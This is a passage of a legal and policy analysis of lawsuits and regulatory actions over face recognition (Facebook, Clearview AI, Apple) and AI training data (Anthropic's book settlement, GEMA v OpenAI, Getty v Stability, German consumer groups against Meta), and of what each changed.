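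Meta gave other reasons for shutting down Facebook's face recognition system. In Pesenti (2021), *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, its head of artificial intelligence cites growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and never mentions the case. This omission is only weak evidence that the case played no part, because companies rarely attribute their decisions to lawsuits. Thorbecke (2021), in *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system*, pointed to mounting pressure from advocacy groups. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggested that the feature was no longer worth keeping when users distrusted the company.

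The lawsuit is more likely to have caused the earlier change, from scanning by default to scanning by consent. Facebook made face recognition opt-in in 2019, while the case was pending, and its product manager told Donato under oath that the opt-in default would apply globally. But in July 2019 the FTC also fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data, and the accompanying order required Facebook to get users' express consent before extending its use of face recognition beyond what it had told them. Both the threat of BIPA damages and the FTC order gave Facebook reason to ask for consent, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

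Making face recognition opt-in may have led indirectly to its shutdown. By 2021 a little over a third of Facebook's daily users had agreed to it, according to Pesenti's post, so a feature that once covered nearly everyone had become much less useful. Some legal risk also remained, because software that looks for a consenting friend in a group photo first has to examine the strangers next to them. It seems that the lawsuit made the feature more expensive and less valuable, and that Meta's wider reputation problems were the deciding factor in the shutdown.

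Meta kept DeepFace, its face recognition software, according to Jurist's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently meant to identify people seen through Meta's smart glasses, inside an app on some 50 million phones. Meta said it was only exploring the idea, although parts of the code had been there since January, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The company removed the code a day after WIRED's discovery, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Bad press prompted the removal and courts had little to do with it, though the $650 million Meta paid under BIPA gives it an extra reason to worry about such coverage.

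### Features that Illinois does without

Some companies avoid BIPA by not offering certain products or features in Illinois. Sony brought its robot dog Aibo to the United States in 2018 but did not sell it in Illinois. Aibo uses a camera to recognise familiar people, and Sony told customers that this analysis might fall under the state's biometric law. For years, Google has made familiar-face alerts on its Nest cameras unavailable in Illinois.

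Both products scan people who never bought them. A company can ask the owner of a doorbell camera to sign a consent form, but it can't do the same with the postman. The company can either withdraw the feature from Illinois or accept a legal risk that grows with every visitor. Withdrawing it deprives residents of something they may have wanted, but gives some protection to people who would rather not be scanned at a neighbour's door.

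Apple's Photos app groups pictures by the faces in them. Apple offers this feature in Illinois despite the legal risk, and users there have brought a class action. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge held that the faceprints count as Apple's even when they are encrypted in its cloud, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. The judge also decertified one of the three classes. Apple now has to settle or go to trial over the other two, according to Holland (2026) in *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*.

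### Clearview AI in the United States

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, collects photographs from public websites and social media and converts the faces in them into numerical descriptions. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The people in the database never signed up with Clearview, so the company can't rely on terms of use or a consent screen as Facebook could.

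Lawsuits against Clearview followed a *New York Times* exposé in January 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, brought one and settled it in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. Since May 2022 or earlier, it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion by Judge Hamilton (2026), *In re Clearview AI*. Much like a German association's injunction, the ACLU's suit closed off a line of business but brought no compensation for the people in the database.

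The class actions sought money that Clearview did not have. Even if only a million Illinois residents were in the database, the minimum damages would be $1 billion, more than four times the company's later valuation. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions. The lead lawyer for the class wrote that the company and his clients were "trapped together on a sinking ship" (quoted in National Law Review, *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI*).

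He therefore negotiated for the class to get the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, payable if the company went public or was sold. The parties valued the company at $225 million as of January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's final approval. The lawyers were to receive 39.1%, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. That would leave about $31.5 million, less other costs, for everyone in the United States whose face is in the database. A district judge approved the deal on 20 March 2025.

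All eight original class representatives had refused the Clearview settlement, and the lead lawyer replaced them with four others. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia objected to the lack of an injunction. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, appealed on behalf of two class members. It argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they had sued over, because their payment would grow with Clearview's business.

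That criticism is partly right about deterrence. A fine per scan makes each scan more expensive, while a 23% stake takes the same share of the company's value whatever the company does. The owners therefore still gain most from the most profitable course, which may well be to collect more faces. The stake makes the business less rewarding overall and might discourage future founders, but it would have given Clearview itself no reason to change.

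The Seventh Circuit rejected both objections on 13 July 2026, reasoning that an injunction would probably have required a trial, which might have used up Clearview's assets, and that any payment in equity is uncertain. It nevertheless threw out the settlement because of how it divided the money. Each Illinois resident was to get ten shares, each resident of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Every representative who approved this split lived in one of those four states. The judges accepted that Illinois claims may well be worth more, but nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who were to get one share. A similar objection to Apple's Siri settlement failed because the promised feature had the same value on every eligible phone. The value of a privacy claim against Clearview varies by state because the laws differ, and such differences make any nationwide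 privacy settlement hard to build.

Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that the case is open again. The parties may negotiate a new deal or litigate. More than six years after the first lawsuits, the class has received nothing.

Clearview has also changed its practices from state to state. Hamilton notes that it has extended its opt-out or stopped doing business when a new privacy law required it, and names California and Virginia. Public authorities do nearly all the enforcement of those two states' privacy statutes, and individuals cannot sue under them over a face scan. Clearview complied anyway, so the prospect of a class action cannot be its only reason for changing its practices.

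### Clearview AI in Europe

European regulators have imposed harsher penalties on Clearview, but none is known to have collected its fine. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 for violating the GDPR and ordered it to stop processing their residents' faces. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Dutch regulator gave the same order in 2024 and fined the company €30.5 million, bringing the total to about €96 million. Clearview maintains that it has no office or customers in the European Union, that the GDPR does not apply to it and that the Dutch fine is unenforceable.

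Britain is the exception because Clearview went to court there. The Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and served an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in Britain or only its customers do, and whether work for foreign police forces takes it outside British law. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is presumably because it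 can't easily tell which of its pictures show British residents.

Clearview could ignore the other regulators because an authority can collect a fine only where it can reach the company's money or people. French officials can't seize money from a bank account in New York, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. But an American court can enforce the ACLU's settlement and punish a breach as contempt. Clearview also needs American investors, who would hesitate to fund a company with an unpaid judgment in the United States.

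Most American states have adopted a uniform law that lets their courts enforce foreign judgments awarding money to private claimants, but not fines or penalties. A Dutch foundation that won compensation for residents under the WAMCA could therefore try to collect it in New York, while the Dutch regulator could not collect its fine there. Clearview would argue that the Dutch court had no jurisdiction over a company without business in the Netherlands, and it might win. But for a developer that keeps its assets out of Europe, a European class judgment could be a more serious threat than a larger fine.

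Regulators and campaigners are looking for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025. Action against the managers could have an effect even if the company has no assets in Europe, because they might want to travel there.

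## Training on copyrighted works: authors against Anthropic, GEMA against OpenAI

American copyright law, like the Illinois law on face scans, provides for statutory damages. Authors and publishers used them to get $1.5 billion from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, over pirated books. Germany has no such fixed sums. The music rights society GEMA won a judgment against OpenAI there over song lyrics, but the court has not yet set the damages.

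### What Anthropic copied

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they accused the company of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept both kinds of copies in a central digital library and drew on it for training.

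In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each of these uses was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

- **Training:** Alsup considered it fair use, because the model learned from the books in order to write something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.
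- **Scanning bought books:** this was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed.
- **Downloading pirated books to build a library:** this was not fair use, even if Anthropic later bought the same title. Alsup sent this part of the case to trial.

Two days later another judge on the same court ruled for Meta in a similar lawsuit by thirteen authors. He had not certified a class, so his ruling bound only those thirteen.

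### From three writers to 482,460 books

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. Each book needed a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The class was practical because the lawyers could match the libraries' catalogues with the public register. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, another pirated collection, because its records made the books too hard to identify.

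The final list has 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million downloads, partly because the downloads could include several copies of the same book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) points out that the registration rule also excluded many authors. American law reserves statutory damages for works registered in time, and many foreign publishers never register. Eight Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the class or the list. They can still sue Anthropic themselves, but for unregistered books they would have to prove their losses.

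The Copyright Act allows one award for each work, however often the defendant copied it. The table applies the Act's sums to the final list of works.

| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | minimum if the infringer had no reason to know | $96 million |
| $750 | ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $30,000 | maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
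| $150,000 | maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Without a class, the three writers would have sued over a handful of books. If there had been ten, and a jury had awarded the maximum statutory damages for each, Anthropic would have owed $1.5 million, a risk a company can take to establish a legal principle. Class certification raised the possible maximum to tens of billions of dollars and the ordinary minimum to several hundred million.

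Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to review the certification. It settled in August 2025, less than six weeks after the class was certified and before the appeals court had decided whether to take the case, so nobody knows whether the class would have survived an appeal. The timing suggests that certification contributed to the settlement, but it could not have been the only cause. Alsup had already rejected the company's main defence for the pirated library, and a trial was due in December.

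Relative to the statutory minimum, Anthropic paid far more than Facebook, probably because the claim against it was stronger. Facebook settled its face recognition case for 9% of the minimum it would have owed had it lost completely, while Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum, though only 2% of the maximum.

### What Anthropic paid and who receives it

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little given the $150,000 maximum. She replied in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing. A multi-billion-dollar verdict might also have failed on appeal, for the due process reasons that troubled the judge in Facebook's case.

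Rights holders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, by April 2026. In the Facebook case, 22% of the class filed claims. The sums at stake probably explain part of the high claim rate, as with Volkswagen's American payments. Publishers could also claim for thousands of titles at once, and the administrator sent notices to potential owners of nearly every work on the list. Rights holders submitted only 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 works.

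The class lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund and then for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8%. She valued their hours at their usual rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. This method keeps lawyers from earning very large fees merely because a class is large. It also makes future cases of this kind less attractive to them, although most firms would still accept nearly four times their usual rates.

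The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after fees and costs, according to Writer Beware. Authors and publishers usually split this equally if their contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so it could receive about $21 million. Many authors resent the split because they consider themselves most harmed by the piracy.

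The settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that first payments of about 70% of each award would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Faisal reports that $2,203.56 per work arrived that week. The other 30% depends on Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million plus interest, originally due in September 2027. Faisal writes that Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November brought the deadline forward to about 19 December.

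Three appeals followed the approval. Two came from law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award. *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that, under the agreement, a dispute solely about fees does not delay payments to members. A class member filed the third appeal on 31 August, objecting among other things to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The first payments have gone out despite the appeals.

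Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. It doesn't have to delete or retrain any model, as some objectors had asked. Others wanted Claude to credit its sources or Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. The judge considered all these demands beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that none of its commercially released models was trained on the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets, but AP (2026) describes the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books.

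Class members gave up their claims over past copying and training but kept claims over Claude's output and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. A hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since sued separately. One of them is the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whose late opt-out the judge accepted because she had suffered a stroke.

### GEMA against OpenAI

GEMA manages rights that composers, lyricists and music publishers entrust to it by contract. It licenses their works, for instance to broadcasters and concert organisers, collects the fees and passes them on. Because its members have given it the right to exploit their works, GEMA can sue in its own name when someone infringes that right. It therefore doesn't need association standing, a judge to certify a class or members to register for the case.

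According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, in November 2024 over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes how users who entered simple prompts received large parts of the lyrics word for word.

The Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the language models contained the lyrics. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), treats memorised text as a copy under German copyright law, because the text is physically fixed in the model and a prompt can make it readable. The judges inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts. This makes the claim unusually easy to prove, since any songwriter can ask a chatbot for a lyric and compare the result, whereas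 Volkswagen's customers couldn't have discovered the test-detecting software by driving their cars.

OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to build a training dataset. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court did not extend the exception to training itself. The court also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced.

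GEMA won three things:

- **An injunction.** OpenAI must not reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary of the case.
- **Information.** OpenAI has to tell GEMA about its use of the lyrics, which GEMA needs in order to calculate its claim.
- **Damages in principle.** OpenAI owes compensation, but the court has not set an amount.

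The judges rejected a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The damages are likely to be modest. A German claimant can claim compensation based on its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee, and a fee for the lyrics of nine songs would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The court's reasoning matters more than the money, because it could apply to any other song in GEMA's repertoire whose lyrics a model can reproduce. A developer facing that risk might well prefer to license the whole repertoire.

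GEMA's case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The law professor Achim Förster noted in April 2026 lecture slides that some legal scholars agree with the finding on memorisation (Förster (2026)). If the higher court rejects that finding, GEMA will lose most of what it won.

On 31 July 2026 the same Munich judges went further, prohibiting the developer of an AI music generator from copying the songs at issue for training even in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The published version of LG München I (2026) does not name the parties, but the case is apparently GEMA's lawsuit against the American company Suno over six songs. Any fine would probably be hard to collect from assets in the United States, as with the European fines against Clearview.

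Authors and songwriters gain little from the EU's representative actions, because these protect consumers and people who write books or songs for a living act as traders. The laws that qualified entities can enforce through these actions do not include copyright law. German law lets very small businesses register for a redress action, so a self-employed novelist might qualify in theory. But a consumer association would have to bring the case, and it has little reason to spend staff time and money on authors' licence fees.

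A collecting society fills this gap only where its members have given it the relevant rights. A foundation could also sue for authors under the Dutch WAMCA, which isn't limited to consumers.

### Getty Images and the missing list

An English case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, failed at an earlier stage. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability of training the generator on its photographs. A co-claimant, the photography company Thomas M. Barwick, wanted to sue on behalf of about 50,000 photographers who had licensed work exclusively to Getty. English law allows one claimant to represent others who have "the same interest" in a case without each of them signing up.

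On 14 January 2025 the High Court refused to let Barwick represent the class. The class consisted of photographers whose works Stability had used and infringed, so the court would have had to decide much of the case before it could tell who belonged. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that there was no definitive list of the works used in training and no way at that stage to identify the members (Global Legal Post's *Blow for Getty Images after UK judge removes class representative*). The photographers also had different licences. Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* describes the decision as one in a series of failed attempts to bring such claims since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling in a case against Google.

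A month later the court let Getty sue on behalf of photographers who were parties to specified licence agreements, Freshfields reported. The court applied a different rule, which covers people who share a claim with the claimant, and the contracts identified those people. This didn't help the photographers, because Getty dropped its claim over the training during the trial, for lack of evidence that it had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the court rejected its remaining copyright claim, reasoning that the model did not store copies of the pictures. One week later the Munich court found that OpenAI's models did store copies of lyrics. The facts differed, because GEMA could show that the models output the lyrics almost unchanged.

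Both attempts to represent large groups turned on whether the rights holders could be identified. Anthropic's downloads came with catalogues, so the lawyers could list the books and find their owners, but Stability's training data came with no comparable list of photographers. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to document their training data less carefully, since good records make it easier for a class to sue.

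### What developers changed

Anthropic's duty to destroy the pirated files is the clearest change caused by a lawsuit. Its move to buying books began before the authors sued in August 2024, so their class action can't have caused it. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had become wary of pirated copies for legal reasons, and in early 2024 it hired a former Google Books manager to obtain books in other ways. The general risk of copyright claims may have prompted the move, because authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023.

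The settlement makes buying books look cheap. If buying and scanning a book cost a hypothetical $30, seven million books would cost $210 million. Buying them would save a developer money on average if it put the chance of a $1.5 billion piracy bill above 14%. If the developer considered only the 482,460 works on the list, the threshold would be about 1%. Other companies can do the same calculation, so I expect most to avoid pirate libraries from now on.

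Authors would gain little from such caution. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy one second-hand copy, which earns the author nothing, and train on it any number of times. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* suggests that the case could be seen as more of a win for AI companies than for publishing. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes the settlement as the first among dozens of AI copyright lawsuits.

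Under the Munich court's ruling, a developer such as OpenAI needs a licence or a model that can't recite the work, and buying a copy is not enough. A filter could stop the chatbot from displaying lyrics, but the court also considers the lyrics stored in the model a copy. OpenAI could perhaps comply with the part of the order about stored lyrics by running its models on servers outside Germany.

Licensing has advanced in music, in large part because of American record companies. Warner Music, which had sued Suno in 2024, settled in return for a licensing deal in November 2025, two weeks after the Munich judgment against OpenAI. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones. The Munich judgment may have strengthened the case for a deal, but Warner's own lawsuit, with statutory damages of up to $150,000 per song, is the more obvious explanation.

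## Training on users' posts: German consumer groups against Meta

Unlike GEMA's songwriters, people who post on Facebook or Instagram would struggle to claim a licence fee. But European data protection law covers what they write about themselves and others, and consumer associations can enforce that law for them. In May 2025 the consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) went to court to stop Meta from training its AI models on users' public posts, but lost eleven days after filing.

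### The plan and the pause

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta for the whole EU, because the company runs its European business from Dublin. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in the EU. On 10 June Meta announced that training would begin on 26 June.

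Meta relied on legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. This legal basis in the GDPR lets a company process personal data it needs for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that purpose. Those people can object, but the company may use the data of everyone who does not.

On 6 June the privacy organisation noyb said it had asked regulators in 11 countries to intervene. The consumer centre sent Meta a warning letter. The Irish regulator then asked Meta to delay training on users' posts, and Meta agreed.

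In September the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate, for an opinion on AI models. In its December 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training and gave regulators criteria for judging each case. Meta welcomed the opinion as confirmation of its original approach, but the criteria are too general to confirm it.

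Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced the restart on 14 April. The company would use adults' public posts and comments, and people's conversations with its AI assistant. Users would receive a notice in the app and by email, with a link to an objection form. Training would begin on 27 May and could use everything a user had shared publicly since opening the account.

### An urgent application under association standing

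The consumer centre used its standing as an association under the UKlaG, the German act on injunctions, to enforce the GDPR without a Facebook user as claimant. It also invoked the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts what the largest platforms may do. The court rejected Meta's argument that an association could not enforce the DMA. On the court's view, German associations can act against a platform without waiting for the European Commission, the DMA's main enforcer.

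The centre sent Meta another warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied for an urgent order at the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May. Several rules sped up the case. Lawsuits under the UKlaG start at a higher regional court, one level above where most large civil cases begin. For urgent orders, the act adopts a presumption of urgency from unfair competition law, so the association doesn't have to prove urgency. The judges make a provisional decision based on what the documents and written statements show to be more likely than not. They must also consult the data protection authority, here the Hamburg commissioner, because Meta has an office in Hamburg. The court held a six-hour hearing on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

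The centre risked little money because German law caps the value of a dispute, even when the injunction sought would protect every Facebook user in the country.

An association that sues also decides what the judges examine. The consumer centre limited its application to public posts, so the court did not consider whether Meta may train on people's conversations with its AI assistant. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that these conversations may be private and more sensitive than anything people post publicly.

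### Why the court sided with Meta

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a test with three steps. The Cologne judges applied it as follows:

1. The company must pursue a legitimate interest. An economic interest is enough, and Meta wanted to build an assistant that understands regional customs.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. The centre suggested anonymised or artificially generated data instead, but the judges saw no alternative that would work as well.
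3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The judges noted that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Meta also removed details such as names and telephone numbers, and users had about six weeks to object or to make their posts private.

The third step depended partly on what users could have expected. In the court's view, users should have expected AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start, even though it postponed the training. They could not have foreseen it when they wrote earlier posts, but the judges considered the right to object sufficient protection. That right does not help people who appear in someone else's post. The judges acknowledged this but thought the harm to each person was small, since a single mention would probably be lost among so much training data.

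The court had more difficulty with sensitive information. The GDPR forbids companies to process data about matters such as health, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not a post about a friend's illness. The judges accepted that Meta's training data would include such posts, but held that the ban would apply only once the friend had asked Meta to remove the information, an idea they took from a 2019 European Court of Justice ruling on search engines. They reasoned that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large amounts of data in the EU, which lawmakers who want Europe to lead in AI cannot have intended.

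The DMA forbids large platforms from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. The court took this to mean linking a person's Facebook data with their Instagram data, for instance to build a profile. It held that putting partly de-identified posts from both services into one unsorted training set did not count as combining data.

### The critics' reply

Commercial lawyers mostly welcomed the ruling. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) calls it convincing and warns that a blanket ban on personal data would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. Taylor Wessing cautions that the ruling does not automatically clear other companies, because each has to show that it needs the data and has protected the people concerned.

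Pesch considers the court's reasoning fundamentally flawed. She objects that the GDPR never allows companies to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. On the DMA, she argues that lawmakers wanted to stop dominant platforms from using their huge stores of data to gain an advantage over competitors. Pooling posts from two services gives Meta that advantage whether or not it links one person's records. This is probably her strongest point, because the court conceded that the rule's purpose supported a broader reading.

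She also argues that researchers still know too little about how often models reproduce personal data from their training. Meta has released its Llama models for download and can hardly recall copies already downloaded. The judgment never names Llama, but the judges recognised that a model can memorise personal data and that countless people would be able to use the model at issue. They differ from Pesch mainly over who should bear the uncertainty. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, but in urgent proceedings Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than not.

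Pesch spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the consumer centre's side. They told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly violate the DMA and had suggested a delay of two or three months, which Meta refused. The next day the court ruled for Meta. The judges may have changed their minds, and one of the two attendees had an interest in the outcome.

Pesch also criticises the evidence. Meta supported its reading of the DMA with an excerpt from a Commission decision that was still confidential, so neither the judges nor the consumer centre could read the rest. The Commission published the full decision in June, and Pesch notes that it concerned advertising based on user profiles. Urgent proceedings suit associations because they are fast and cheap, but here they also favoured Meta, which held the information.

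### SOMI's late application in Schleswig

The Dutch foundation SOMI made the next attempt. As a qualified entity, it can also sue in Germany. It used the same law firm as the consumer centre, sent Meta a warning letter on 13 June 2025 and applied for an urgent injunction on 27 June, a month after training had begun. SOMI also sued Snapchat in 2026 and is claiming damages from X.

The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August without deciding whether the training was lawful. SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April, when members of its management received the notices, and the court held that SOMI had disproved the presumption of urgency by waiting. According to the court, an association has to apply before a practice starts if the practice was announced more than a month ahead. SOMI argued that EU law sets no such deadline and that Meta's new privacy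 policy went further than its announcement, because it mentioned data from advertising partners. The court rejected both arguments and ordered SOMI to pay the costs.

Pesch finds it odd to refuse an injunction against a current practice because the claimant could have sought one before the practice began. The rule encourages associations to act before harm occurs, which matters for AI training because it is hard to remove data from a trained model. But a second association can't safely wait for the first one's case to be decided before it files. The consumer centre's lawyers received the reasoned Cologne judgment on 13 June, after SOMI's deadline had passed.

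The Schleswig judgment may still help later claimants because the judges considered it certain that Meta's model itself contains personal data about private individuals. They inferred this from Meta's admission that the model might reveal such data, though Meta called the probability extremely low. Three months later, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics in OpenAI's models.

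### noyb's warning letter and the missing main action

noyb sent Meta its own warning letter in May 2025. It is a qualified entity too, and it argued that Meta should ask users for consent. If a tenth of them agreed, noyb wrote, Meta would have enough material to learn European languages. It also threatened a redress action for damages. At €500 for each of roughly 400 million users, it put the total at around €200 billion.

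The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) wrote to Meta in the same month. Its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) calls it "highly questionable" that Meta's interest could override users' rights. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reports that Meta dismissed noyb's letter as one of several "copycat actions" by a vocal minority of activists.

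The €200 billion figure would require every user to take part and a court to award each of them €500. Neither is likely, and users outside the court's country would have to opt in. If 6% took part, the same share as in the German action over Amazon Prime, 24 million people would claim a total of €12 billion, and noyb would still have to prove both the violation and the harm. Meta began training on schedule, so it evidently thought the risk worth taking.

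Meta has not had to defend itself against such a claim so far. In November 2026, noyb's public register of its collective actions still listed an injunction against Meta over AI training as "planned", with no court or filing date. In the meantime, noyb had filed another case against the credit agency CRIF in Vienna and was planning two more. Because noyb has to choose its cases, it could leave the Meta action unfiled for a long time.

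The Cologne ruling is final only as an urgent decision. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* explains that the law allows no appeal against it to the Federal Court of Justice. The consumer centre could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, known as main proceedings, in which judges examine the evidence fully and can refer questions to the European Court of Justice. After the ruling, the centre's head, Wolfgang Schuldzinski, said that considerable doubts about the legality remained, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. The centre announced that it would consider main proceedings, but it does not appear to have started any, so no higher court has reviewed the Cologne court's reasoning.

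An ordinary lawsuit against Snapchat went better. vzbv's *Urteil* reports that the Cologne Regional Court upheld the federation's complaint that the platform's AI chatbot unlawfully used minors' data for advertising.

### What changed Meta's plans

The two German cases required little from Meta beyond management time and legal work, and it paid users nothing. The pause hurt Meta more because it delayed training on European posts by eleven months. Meta's AI assistant also reached Europe long after it reached the United States.

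Besides the delay, European users got notices in 2024 and 2025, more time to decide whether to object, and an objection form that was easier to use. Meta also promised to remove identifying details from the data and to filter both the training data and the model's answers. Meta wrote in its April 2025 announcement that it had trained models for other regions on public content since launch, but it described the notices and the form only for people in the EU. American federal law gives users no general right to object to such training, so Meta had no comparable legal reason to offer them one.

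Meta's objection form doesn't cover what other people post about a user, and an objection has no effect on a model that Meta has already trained. Pesch nevertheless concedes that Meta gave users more control than its rivals did, since many users of X learned from a viral post that X was training on their tweets by default.

The Irish regulator deserves most of the credit for these changes. Its statement of 21 May 2025 presents them as Meta's response to its recommendations, and they were in place before the Cologne court heard the case. Regulators have an interest in taking credit, but two comparisons support the Irish account:

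- In Britain, where the German cases had no force, Meta also paused and then changed its approach to satisfy the data protection authority, as ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data* reports.
- LinkedIn informed the Irish regulator of similar plans in March 2025. According to the Data Protection Commission's annual report for 2025, it then agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period and to filter out sensitive material such as trade union content.

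LinkedIn's concession on the period goes further than anything Meta is known to have accepted. Neither the regulator nor the Cologne court made Meta exclude posts from before June 2024 from training, although the court had found that the users who wrote them could not have expected this use.

The associations probably had more influence on the original pause. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* attributes it to noyb's complaints, while Meta told users it was responding to regulators' feedback. Both accounts can be true. The Irish regulator had known of the plan since March 2024, but Meta agreed to stop only in June, days after noyb had complained to 11 authorities at once. noyb may have achieved more with those complaints, which cost it no court fees, than the consumer centre and SOMI did in court.

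Losing in court may have left users worse off. At the Cologne hearing, the Hamburg commissioner announced that he would begin an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. He dropped the plan four days after the ruling, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. The Cologne judges had seen support for their decision in the fact that the Irish regulator had not prohibited the training.

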